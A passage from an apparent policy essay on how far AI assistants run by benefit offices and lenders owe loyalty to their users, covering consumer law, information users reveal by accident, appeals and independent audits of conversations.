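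However, the directive covers only traders dealing with consumers. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2013 that a public health insurance fund could count as a trader when it misled members about leaving. But an office that decides someone's benefit or room isn't selling anything, so the engineer would have to rely on administrative law. Neither the directive nor the AI Act helps a woman in Mumbai using an Indian charity's chatbot.

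### How loyal can a provider's assistant be?

Trustees and lawyers have a duty of loyalty, which means they must put the interests of the people they serve ahead of their own. The legal scholar Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that companies holding people's data should owe those people similar duties. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company's directors also owe loyalty to its shareholders, who may profit when the company acts against its users' interests.

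Public offices can more easily justify limiting what an assistant does for its user, because they have to be fair to taxpayers and other claimants. An assistant loyal only to the mother might help her leave a lodger's rent off her claim, and the office is right to forbid that. A lender also can't be expected to run an assistant that sends customers to its rivals.

A narrower duty would let the provider decide what the assistant does, but not use it against the user. The assistant wouldn't mislead her, hide her rights from her, or collect information under the pretence of helping. The lender's assistant could still discuss only the lender's own loans, as long as it told customers so and made clear that borrowing €300 now means repaying €390 by June.

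The hardest question is what the assistant should do with information a user reveals by accident. Suppose the mother mentions her lodger while asking about a heating grant. The office has a legitimate reason to want to know, but if the assistant quietly passes it on, she and her neighbours will learn not to tell it anything. The assistant should warn people at the start that the office can use what they say. It should also let them ask general questions without giving their names, so the mother can find out whether a lodger's rent counts before she reports it.

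### Complaining, appealing and reaching a person

Rules about loyalty don't help much if the mother can't challenge a bad answer. When the assistant can't help or delivers bad news, it should tell her aloud how to reach a person, how to appeal and the deadline for appealing.

The office could also treat "this is wrong, I need that money" as the start of an appeal. It would record the date, and a caseworker would call to ask whether she wants to go ahead. That way, she would keep her right to appeal even if she didn't know the word for it. If her phone is borrowed, she should choose when the caseworker calls and what they say if someone else answers.

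The engineer needs a complaints body that the reception office doesn't control, and the officials who decide on her room should not be able to see its records. The assistant should tell every user about this body, because if it told only those who sounded unhappy, she might reasonably wonder who else had noticed her unhappiness.

Even a good complaints system will miss people who don't know that anything went wrong. If a false statement about eligibility misleads 200 people and 2% of them complain, the office gets four complaints and may dismiss them as isolated cases. An independent reviewer could find faults that nobody has complained about by checking a random sample of conversations. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects one conversation in a hundred.
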